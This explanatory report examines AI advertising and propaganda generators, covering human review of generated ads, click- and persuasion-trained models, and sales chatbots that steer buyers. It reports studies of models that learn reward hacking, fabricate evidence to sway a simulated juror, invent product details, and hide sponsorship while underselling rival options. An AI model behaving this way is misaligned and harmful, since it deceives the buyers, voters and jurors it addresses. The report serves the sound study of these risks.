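# Misuse of AI systems that write advertising and propaganda, and whether human review is an adequate control

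## Persuasive text generators and the two usual safeguards

A persuasive text generator is a language model used to write text meant to change what people buy, believe or do. Retailers and advertising platforms use such models for search advertisements and product descriptions, companies build sales chatbots on them, and political operators use them for posts and articles. Dishonest shops can use the same models to misdescribe their goods. Developers usually point to two safeguards against this risk. In human review, a person checks the generated text before it reaches its audience and can reject or change it. Content exclusion automatically keeps out certain kinds of text by filtering the data a model learns from, blocking phrases or topics, or having the model refuse requests.

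### How a language model comes to write advertisements

Older advertising software filled slots in templates that people had written, so in effect a person had already read most of every advertisement. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a stock phrase, "Purchase Your Dream", to which the software adds a keyword such as "Vehicle".

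A language model removes that guarantee. It is a neural network that estimates the probability of the next word in a sequence (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, *Text Generation*, 2026). Software adds one of the likely words to the text and repeats the process until the text is complete. Nothing in this process checks the text against the product being advertised. *Interactor* (2026), which describes an advertising system at the Chinese search company Baidu, includes a draft advertisement for electric pianos that promised free shipping. The seller's page offered delivery to the door but did not describe it as free. An automated checker caught the phrase, and the model left it out of the next draft.

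Developers adapt a general model to advertising in a second round of training. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta did this in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. Meta trained the version it released in November 2023 to imitate example advertisements. A larger model had produced these examples by rewriting existing advertisements, following instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question". For a successor, AdLlama, the team used past click-through rates (the share of an advertisement's displays that lead to a click) to train a reward model, which scores text. They then trained AdLlama to write text that scored well.

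### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and propaganda

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind and several universities, classifies persuasion in a way that suits generated text. Persuasion is its umbrella term for influence on a person's beliefs or actions that the person could in principle resist. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts and sound reasons. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a form of manipulation.

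An advertisement for an imaginary air purifier is rational persuasion if it accurately states the purifier's measured performance in a room of a given size and the yearly cost of filters. "Every night you wait, your baby breathes this in. Order before midnight" is manipulation because it relies on guilt and urgency, even if it contains no false statement. "Doctors have shown that it prevents asthma" is deception if no doctor has shown this. If the manufacturer invents a parents' association whose members spend months posting that limits on traffic fumes are useless and that families must clean their own air, the campaign is propaganda, even if the posts never mention the purifier.

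Philosophers do not agree on where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which define it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. Most people call guilt trips and nagging manipulative even though both are hard to miss, which counts against a well-known account of manipulation as hidden influence. According to the entry, a selection of accurate information might also manipulate. If the purifier's maker ran five tests and advertised the best, every word could be true. People can also combine manipulation with good reasons, like the fitness coach described by El-Sayed and colleagues who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Here, manipulation means influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement,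 as opposed to giving them reasons.

Propaganda is even harder to define. The University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?* lists seventeen definitions from 1927 to 2015, and they conflict. One from 1990 covers any communication that mainly serves the interests of whoever is communicating, which would include every advertisement. One from 1989 calls propaganda an open attempt at influence, whereas *Overcome the fragmentation in online propaganda literature* follows the scholars Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell in treating concealment as the crucial difference between persuasion, which is open about its aim, and propaganda, which is disguised as information.

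"Influence operation" is a narrower and more useful term for online propaganda. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines it as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, whether or not the message is true. The invented parents' association qualifies even if every study it cites is real, so a reviewer who checked only the facts would pass all of its posts.

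### The claim that people check the text first

Duan, Li and colleagues (2021) made an early and unusually specific version of the human-review claim in *Query-Variant Advertisement Text Generation with Association Knowledge*, a paper first circulated in 2020. They used data from the search advertising system of Tencent's QQ Browser to build a model that rewrites an advertisement to fit the user's search. Someone searching for a phone with a good camera would see the camera mentioned, while someone else would see the processor. They wrote in their ethics statement that human annotators would check the generated advertisements before they went live, to keep fake and misleading text from users. The annotators accepted 85.80% of the advertisements, a rate the team considered good enough for industrial use.

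Annotators stopped 14.2% of the texts, or about one in seven, so the check was not a formality. The acceptance rate does not show how many bad advertisements they accepted, because it combines the effects of the catch rate (the share of bad texts that a reviewer stops) and the false alarm rate (the share of acceptable texts that a reviewer wrongly stops). Reviewers who differ greatly on these two rates can have the same 85.80% acceptance rate. The numbers below are invented, but each row ends with 858 acceptances in 1,000.

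| Imagined reviewers | Bad ads written | Bad ads stopped | Good ads stopped | Bad ads released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never make a mistake | 142 | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Catch half of the bad ads | 200 | 100 | 42 | 100 |
| Reject one in seven at random | 200 | 28 | 114 | 172 |

Duan and colleagues did not publish anything that would distinguish these cases, such as a second check of the accepted texts. In a separate comparison, three professional reviewers of online text judged 500 cases for attractiveness, informativeness and fluency, but not for truth. Even on attractiveness, the correlation between the judges was only 0.44. One of the sample advertisements in the paper answers a search about indigestion with an offer of "professional interpretation and suggestions", though neither the search nor the advertiser's keywords ("eat", "not" and "digest") mentioned a professional. The advertiser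 may have employed one, but a reviewer who saw only the text could not know.

Five years later, a team at Amazon published the figures missing from such a calculation. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025) reported that annotators accepted 97.21% of 150,000 generated advertisements. The team rechecked a random sample of these decisions and found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were wrong. They calculated an overall error rate of 3.71% and took this as confirmation that the reviews were trustworthy.

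The same numbers imply that annotators correctly rejected about 3,000 bad advertisements and approved about 4,400, a catch rate of roughly 40%. The team did not calculate this rate, and the rounding in the "3%" figure alone could move it between about 37% and 45%. A low overall error rate is easy to reach when nearly every advertisement is acceptable. A reviewer who approved all 150,000 without reading them would have been wrong only about 5% of the time. The 40% also covers more than deception, since nearly half of the rejections were for irrelevance and only 14% were for overclaiming.

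In *CREATER*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2022) also treated a high acceptance rate as evidence that models were ready for deployment. They combined a banned-word filter with manual checking and reported that 90% to 95% of texts passed. Murakami and colleagues later cited that work in their survey for the finding that about 5% to 10% of generated texts contain claims the source does not support, which is exactly the share the checks had rejected. If they took their figure from there, they treated the rejection rate as the rate of unsupported claims. That is correct only if the checks caught every text with an unsupported claim and rejected no texts for other reasons.

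### Who reviews, and how much they read

"Human review" can refer to four different parties. The developer's annotators, as at Tencent and Amazon, work through model output before it goes live. (Review of training data is another matter. *Design Your Ad* (2026) reports a three-stage manual review of its annotated data, which is no check on what a model writes afterwards.)

The reviewer may instead be the advertiser or whoever else ordered the text. In Meta's tool, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, advertisers see several suggestions beside their own wording and can use, edit or ignore them. In *How to build a Performance Max asset group using generative AI*, Google tells users to check that generated material is accurate and not misleading before they publish it. With another Google feature, advertisers can view the generated texts in their reporting and remove individual ones, according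 to *Text customization frequently asked questions*, but some readers may already have seen them by then.

The platform that carries the text also reviews it. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* describes a review that relies primarily on automated tools and typically finishes within 24 hours. Google's *How automation is used in content moderation* describes a combination of AI and human evaluation, with further review for more nuanced cases. An advertisement can pass on either platform without any employee reading it.

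The last party is the publisher, such as a newspaper or website that publishes generated text under its own name. A publisher can bear editorial responsibility, meaning that a named person or organisation is legally responsible for what is published, and some laws give particular weight to this responsibility.

Some generated text, such as a chatbot's reply to a customer, reaches its reader without human review. El-Sayed and colleagues give the lack of review in such conversations as one reason they treat generative AI as a new kind of persuasion risk.

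The parties also differ in how much text people review. Duan and colleagues described a process in which a person had to approve every candidate text. According to *Interactor*, Baidu now uses automated rules and models to screen every text, and people grade random samples each month. Before the current system launched, people also graded 400 randomly chosen descriptions from it and 400 from the old one. The system has served the main traffic of a search advertising business since late May 2026, after a trial that covered more than 140,000 advertisers.

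This is an audit by sample. It estimates the quality of the whole output and can expose a fault that the developer then corrects for all later texts, but it stops almost no individual advertisement. Even if 400 randomly chosen texts contain no bad ones, the true share of bad texts could still be as high as about 0.75% (at the usual 95% confidence level), or 7,500 in a million. An audit also measures only what its graders look for. Baidu's audit reported the share of "top-grade" descriptions, a measure of quality in which deception is at most one factor.

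### What adequate review would have to do

Human review is an adequate control if reviewers can catch a high proportion of the harms that matter at the volume of text the system produces, and are willing to reject text.

A reviewer needs a tolerable false alarm rate as well as a high catch rate, since rejecting everything would catch every bad text but leave nothing to publish. The catch rate required depends on how much harm the missed texts can do. Missing one in ten does little harm if the texts are poorly targeted advertisements for birthday gifts, but may do a great deal if they are false medical claims.

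Volume matters because the rate has to hold over everything released, including texts nobody read. If people read one text in a hundred, chosen at random, they can directly stop at most about one in a hundred of the bad ones, however careful they are.

Reviewers may not look for the harms that a persuasive text generator is likely to cause. *NaiAD* (2026) presents a dataset for training chatbots to blend sponsored content naturally into their answers. Human reviewers checked all of its source material and a subset of the generated samples for violent, hateful or sexually explicit content and for the promotion of dangerous acts. The list of harms they screened for did not include the obvious risk of such a dataset, which is that readers will not notice they are reading an advertisement.

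Removing manipulative phrases may not be enough either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how successfully it changed people's beliefs or behaviour.

A reviewer's willingness to reject text is the easiest condition to overlook, because reviewers are given different jobs. *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (2026) proposes an automated compliance checker. It recommends human supervision because the software might wrongly flag acceptable copy, so the supervisor's job is to clear text rather than reject it. Reviewers in the early advertising papers faced a different pressure. Developers used a high acceptance rate as evidence that the model was ready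 for use, so each rejection counted against the product they hoped to launch.

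## How training for clicks and sales can produce deceptive text

A model can learn to write misleading advertisements even if nobody asks it to. Developers who want a model to attract clicks have to express that goal as a number, and training shifts the model's writing towards whatever raises that number. Meta's AdLlama is a good case to follow step by step because Jiang and colleagues published the formulas and the results of a large test.

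### From old clicks to new advertisements

Before it had a text generator, Meta offered advertisers a tool for testing several wordings of the same advertisement. Advertisers wrote the wordings themselves and often changed only the text, not the picture, title or target audience, so Jiang and colleagues could attribute a difference in click-through rate to the wording. They took English texts that Facebook had displayed at least 2,000 times each and formed about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click-through rate than the other.

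From these pairs they trained AdLlama's reward model, whose score for a text is *r* in the formulas below. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns two scores into a probability of winning:

P(A draws more clicks than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If texts A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that A wins is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to give the actual winners as high a probability as possible. On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

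The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes a text, the reward model scores it, and software adjusts the language model so that high-scoring texts become more likely. Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

Here *x* is the input and *y* is the model's response. The first term is the reward model's score. The second subtracts the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. This keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. The third term subtracts a penalty for every token (a word or piece of a word), because the model otherwise tended to write overly long advertisements. The weights β and α set how much the two penalties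 count.

No term in the formula refers to the product. Suppose that advertisements with the words "free shipping" drew more clicks in the past, and that every seller who used the words did ship for free. The reward model would correctly learn that the phrase attracts clicks. It could then give the phrase a high score in an advertisement for a seller who charges for delivery, rewarding a false claim even though the claim was true every time it appeared in the training data. New click data would not correct the mistake, because people click before they see the delivery charge. The KL penalty offers little protection, because "free shipping" is already so common in advertising that a model hardly has to change to write it more often.

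Murakami and colleagues describe a 2021 system in which Xiting Wang and others added a second reward to stop a click-trained model from inventing attractive phrases such as "free shipping" and "official site". Without that reward, the share of texts with unsupported claims rose significantly.

Meta's team reported a more visible failure. After a certain amount of training, the scores kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking, which means the model has begun learning to write text that scores well only because of flaws in the reward model. To avoid it, Jiang and colleagues selected a version of AdLlama using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements. That can work for repetition, which anyone can see, but an invented delivery offer reads well, and a person comparing two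 advertisements without the seller's page would have no reason to mark it down.

### What the Facebook test measured

In Meta's tool, the model's text reaches the public only if advertisers select it. They can edit the suggestions and use up to five texts per advertisement. Advertisers presumably know whether they charge for delivery, so they could catch a false claim about it at this step, but they also stand to gain from the clicks.

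For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate example advertisements. The test covered about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (about 3.3% instead of 3.1%). Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations (19.9 each instead of 16.8) for roughly the same number of advertisements. Training with a reward model that was right only 57% of the time was enough to change results in a real market.

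None of these figures measures whether the text is true. Jiang and colleagues use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. Among other goals for future versions, they mention creativity, tone and variety but not accuracy. The extra clicks may have come from clearer writing, exaggeration or both. Meta's focus on clicks is not unusual. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) defines its objective as the click-through rate of the generated text minus that of the human-written text for the same item.

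### Three simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, measured the accuracy of models' writing before and after such training in simulated markets for sales, votes and attention. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each market had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. In all three, El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to their sources.

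OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 personas. Their descriptions read like descriptions of film characters, and the published examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter former star of *Galaxy Quest*. Each persona read two competing texts, gave its thoughts and then chose a product to buy, a candidate to support or a post to like.

El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate the text that most personas preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the personas had thought of both texts. Neither method rewards deception itself. A larger model, GPT-4o, then judged how many of the test texts showed various kinds of bad behaviour.

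| Behaviour | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language (elections) | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
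| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Rates rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell even though the personas preferred the trained model's posts to the old ones.

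The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the rates. Its "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27. Even that difference is uncertain, because GPT-4o judged the pitches three times and two of the three readings were 2.54% both before and after training. The evidence is much stronger for the 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49, and the three readings hardly varied.

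The abstract also combines figures from different training runs. It pairs the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales increase came from rejection fine-tuning, after which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with increases in disinformation and populist language from Qwen, whose gain in that run was 2.4%. The sales and vote gains are percentage points above an even split, so 6.3% means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of its contests with the original model's.

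El and Zou's appendix has stronger evidence on sales. It repeats the experiment with personas defined only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. With text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every measurement after training was higher than every measurement before it. With the same audience, however, election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The outcome evidently depends on the audience as well as the training method.

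The misrepresentation can be ordinary. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials". After training with text feedback, it praised the "soft and flexible silicone material", though the product description did not mention silicone. A specific detail makes a better pitch than a vague one, and the simulated shoppers could not check whether the detail was true.

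El and Zou also tested 49 pairs of sales pitches on people. Each pair had one pitch from the original Llama and one from the Llama trained with text feedback, and people chose which would make them more likely to buy. They preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that training on artificial shoppers can produce text that appeals to real ones. However, the 925 choices came from only 38 people, and the statistical test treats them as independent, so the result is less certain than the published p-value (0.00016) suggests. El and Zou also did not test whether invented details caused the preference.

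The judging also calls for caution. "Disinformation" in this experiment means any number or quantity missing from the source. This definition catches a post that raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from at least 78 to 80, but it would also catch a correct figure from elsewhere and would miss a false claim with no number in it. El and Zou labelled 20 examples of each behaviour by hand, and their labels for misrepresentation matched GPT-4o's in 18 cases. A sample this small cannot rule out a false alarm rate of 1% or 2%, which would matter a great deal when the judge flags only 2% or 3% of pitches. The results make it likely that competition for an audience can increase false claims in small models, but they are a poor guide to how large the increase would be in a real shop.

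### Why fabrication pays

A courtroom experiment produced a much larger effect. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 1,221 trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model acts as prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. A larger model acts as juror and reports its probability of convicting after each of three speeches. The reward is the total change in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Any evidence the prosecutor presents that the list does not support is a fabrication, which makes fabrication easier to identify than in an open debate.

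When the juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, 100 steps of training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model acting as prosecutor. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and almost every trial contained at least one. With a less sceptical juror, who started at 50%, the share of trials with a fabrication was lower, at 73%. The models also fabricated more in conversations outside their training, in which they tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to eat better.

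To see which strategies the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials, adjusting for the strength of each case. The strategies associated with the largest shifts in the juror's belief included fabrication, misrepresentation of evidence and direct pressure to change that belief. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. The reward depended only on the shift, so honest and dishonest strategies that produced the same shift received the same reward.

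Some of the fabrication seems to have been error. Wei and colleagues showed the models' own fabricated claims back to them and asked whether these were true facts of the case. Models with more training more often answered yes. A system can therefore create more false beliefs in readers while becoming worse at recognising that they are false, and a developer who looks only for deliberate lying would miss part of the problem.

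The attempts to fix this are instructive for advertising. Adding definitions of acceptable and unacceptable strategies to the instructions reduced the unacceptable ones by 6% and 14% in the two models tested, but the improvement wore off as training continued. Teaching the models to detect fabrications made them almost perfect at detection and hardly changed their behaviour. Changing the reward worked better. When Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 points for every type of unacceptable strategy in a trial, the number of types per trial fell by more than half. (With the sceptical juror, the largest possible gain in belief is 0.9, so three such strategies cancel even a complete success.)

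The penalty limited how persuasive the models became. Their effect on the juror grew by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% when they were trained on belief alone, with simpler instructions. Some of this difference may be specific to the experiment, because the same model acted as the juror and detected the unacceptable strategies that were penalised. Still, if the penalty does make models much less persuasive, a company that competes on sales has a reason to leave it out.

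### Rewarding accuracy as well as clicks

Baidu has published figures on the same conflict in commercial advertising. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a model, adding one reward at a time. With rewards for length and format only, the text scored 0.881 for "semantic quality", which covers factual correctness, relevance and the avoidance of exaggerated or misleading claims. Its predicted conversion rate, the share of displays that lead to a click and then to a sale or similar result, was 0.128%. Adding a reward for conversions raised the predicted rate to 0.450% and lowered the quality score to 0.658.

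The reward was a prediction based on the search, the advertisement's data and its text, so no real customer had the chance to discover that a newly invented claim was false. With real customers, sales might be a safer target than clicks, because a buyer who discovers a delivery charge can still leave.

Adding a reward for varied wording then lowered predicted conversions to 0.320% and left quality low. When the team rewarded quality too, the quality score recovered to 0.935, but predicted conversions fell to 0.184%. The finished system, which applies some penalties to the particular words that caused them, scored 0.939 for quality, with predicted conversions of 0.203%. The more accurate system was therefore predicted to produce fewer conversions than the most aggressive version. In live use, though, it raised conversions by 9.19% over an older Baidu production model, and 94% of its texts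 passed an automated compliance check, compared with 73% for the older model.

The later Baidu system in *Interactor* makes accuracy part of the writing process. Its reward has three parts: 1 point if the description includes relevant general knowledge, 2 points if the seller's page supports everything specific in it, and 5 times the predicted click-through rate. Predicted click-through rates are around 12%, so the last part contributes only about 0.6 points despite its larger weight. An unsupported claim would have to raise the predicted rate by 40 percentage points to make up for the 2 points it loses.

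A steep penalty was not enough to make the descriptions reliably faithful, meaning that they say only what the advertiser's own page supports. Baidu's earlier model had the same kinds of reward but wrote each description in one attempt, and only 72.6% of its descriptions passed the faithfulness test. The new system drafts a description, receives a written explanation of what is wrong with it and revises it. Its second-to-last version scored 0.798 for faithfulness, with a predicted click-through rate of 12.5%. The final version scored 0.872, with a predicted rate of 12.4%. When the developers trained a model that received only a pass or fail instead of the explanation, faithfulness dropped to 0.706, so it evidently helps to tell the model which phrase was at fault.

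The electric piano advertisement mentioned earlier shows how a revision works. Someone had searched for recommended models. The seller's page listed Yamaha and Medeli pianos, factory-direct sales, a warranty, portable and weighted-key versions, and delivery to the door. The system retrieved advice for beginners, but its draft left the advice out and offered free shipping and a limited-time discount. The checker failed the draft for omitting the advice and for offering free shipping. The revision advises beginners to consider the keyboard, the feel and the brand's reputation, and it replaces "free shipping" with "door-to-door delivery".

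However, the corrected text still offers a limited-time discount. The seller's page, as printed in the paper, does not mention a discount, and the checker's rules require support for every offer and every time-sensitive promise. Unless the system had other information about the seller, the paper's example of a successful correction still contains an unsupported claim that pressures the buyer to hurry.

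The average faithfulness score of 0.872 means that, before the company's filters removed any descriptions, about one in eight still failed, and about one in seven did in health advertising. The evaluation may also overstate the system's performance, because the developers used the same written criteria to train and test the model, although a different model applied them in the test. The checker used in training agreed with human annotators on a little over 80% of 200 examples.

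Unsupported claims are also common without training for clicks. When the developers gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro detailed criteria and some examples, only 56.4% of its descriptions passed the faithfulness test, and the predicted click-through rate was 7.1%. The system trained for both faithfulness and clicks did better on both measures. An unsupported claim in an advertisement therefore does not prove that someone optimised the text for clicks, and avoiding such training does not make a model accurate.

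### When optimisation leads to deception

Training for a persuasive or commercial goal does not always make a model less honest. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards a business goal raised the rate of deception by only 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Such training does not always make a model more persuasive either. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested political texts on 835 people. Fine-tuning a model on persuasive arguments increased its influence, but further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments had no measurable added effect. If a reward hardly changes how a model writes, there is little reason to expect it to change how often the model deceives.

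Where the reward does change a model's behaviour, a penalty for straying from the original model does not reliably prevent deception. The bargaining agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) became less honest when their developers trained them only to get a better deal for themselves. Nothing in the reward favoured deception, and the reward included a KL penalty like AdLlama's.

The pressure towards deception is strongest when a false claim earns more than the best honest text and whoever supplies the feedback cannot check it. The simulated shoppers could not inspect the watch case, and the juror could reward a fabrication as readily as a sound argument. People scrolling through Facebook are in much the same position when they click. The pressure is weaker when the text can still be improved honestly, such as with a clearer sentence or a more relevant selling point, or when the audience can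 see at once that a claim is false. Llama's social media posts show that a model can become more popular while inventing fewer figures.

Developers can discourage unsupported claims by making the penalty for a claim larger than the reward it can bring, and by identifying the phrase to remove. Baidu did this with the system described in *Interactor*, which still increased advertising revenue by 0.74% in a live test. But the system's checker compares the advertisement only with the seller's own page. If the seller falsely promises free shipping there, an advertisement that repeats the promise counts as faithful. A line that makes parents feel guilty for waiting would also pass, as long as it contained no specific claim to check.

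## Commercial manipulation: chatbots that sell, hidden advertising and fake reviews

A sales chatbot writes each reply while the buyer waits and can tailor it to what the buyer has just said, whereas a search advertisement is usually finished before anyone sees it. Companies can also use language models to promote a brand in answers that appear neutral, and dishonest sellers can use them to write reviews from invented customers.

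Inventing customers to sell a product is fraud in the everyday sense of lying to get people's money. But much manipulative selling is legal, such as praising one product, playing down another and urging the customer to decide. The legal risk rises when a shop hides that someone paid for a recommendation. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes a 2015 policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Under that policy, advertising that people cannot identify as advertising is deceptive if it misleads them into believing it is independent. A recommendation can therefore be deceptive even if every statement about the product is true.

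### An experiment with sponsored books

The most direct evidence of what a sales chatbot can do to people's choices comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books and asked each of them to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book. (The team later had to pay them its price instead, but nobody knew this during the experiment.)

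Software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the others. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it received five matching books, one of them sponsored, and recommended them. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions and what they told participants.

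Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score below is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
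| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot had instructions to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, although those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias. It persuaded fewer people that way, but still far more than the neutral chatbot did.

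The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. This does not prove that labels are useless, because the published standard errors are also compatible with a real reduction of about 12 points, and the researchers recruited the labelled group in February 2026, some weeks after the unlabelled one. The labelled group's low detection score is also hard to interpret, because people who saw a "Sponsored" label may not have thought of it as bias. But more than half of the labelled group chose a sponsored book with the label in view, so a shop that discloses its sponsors may satisfy the law and still steer most of its customers.

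Participants could then keep their book or take one dollar. Between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. That seems too strong, because most people in every group gave up their book for a dollar when the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. The result shows only that persuaded participants were no more likely than anyone else to give up their books. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot (roughly one in seven of those who had kept it) and by 1.2 points in the search group.

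In some ways the experiment made persuasion easier than it would be in a real shop. Participants were not spending their own money, and the researchers asked them not to look up the books elsewhere. But a real advertiser could promote products that suited each buyer, instead of choosing them at random as the researchers did.

### How the chatbots steered people

The persuasive chatbots rarely relied on lies. Salvi and colleagues had three language models label the persuasive techniques in each book description, after checking the method against human judgements. Superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. Links to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common, and plausible claims about a book's reception that could not be confirmed from the catalogue were 43 points more common. The difference for demonstrably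 false claims was only 3 points.

The chatbots also undersold books without a sponsor, often by adding caveats or describing them in a flat, unappealing way. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Caveats and flat descriptions were the techniques most strongly associated with readers choosing a sponsored book, ahead of any form of praise. The researchers did not assign these techniques at random, so the association may partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade.

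A reviewer who checked each description for false statements would miss most of this, because a dull summary of a good novel is not false. To recognise the bias, the reviewer would have to compare the descriptions in the same reply and know which book had a sponsor.

A filter that flagged every persuasive technique would not help much either, because it would flag nearly every chatbot reply. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models, using questions based on Reddit posts. Even without instructions to persuade, the models used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of the human comments. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which a good answer often needs.

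### A hint from the operator can be enough

The book chatbots were explicitly instructed to persuade. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a milder instruction. They set up a flight-booking assistant whose operator earned a commission from certain airlines and asked the model to favour them, but did not require it to. A simulated customer then asked for a recommendation. Two flights were available, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much as the other.

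Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, models recommended it to 64.1% of customers whose requests suggested they were well off and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested. The test measured recommendations, not purchases by real people.

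The models rarely lied about the flights, but some left out information that a buyer would want. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 98% of the time, even though Claude was one of the models least likely to recommend the sponsored flight. Selling without false statements can still do serious harm. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender in 71% of cases.

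Buyers who suspect bias can defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test with twelve models and added short requests that a customer might make. The most effective request, which asked for a table of the options, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table may work because it puts the same facts about every option side by side, which makes it harder to undersell one of them. But few people in the book experiment noticed any bias, so few would have had a reason to ask for a table.

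### Why a live conversation leaves nothing to approve

Before a sales conversation starts, a person can review the operator's model, instructions, catalogue and any list of sponsors, but not the sales pitch itself. The model writes the pitch during the conversation, and each reply depends on what the buyer has said and on the earlier replies.

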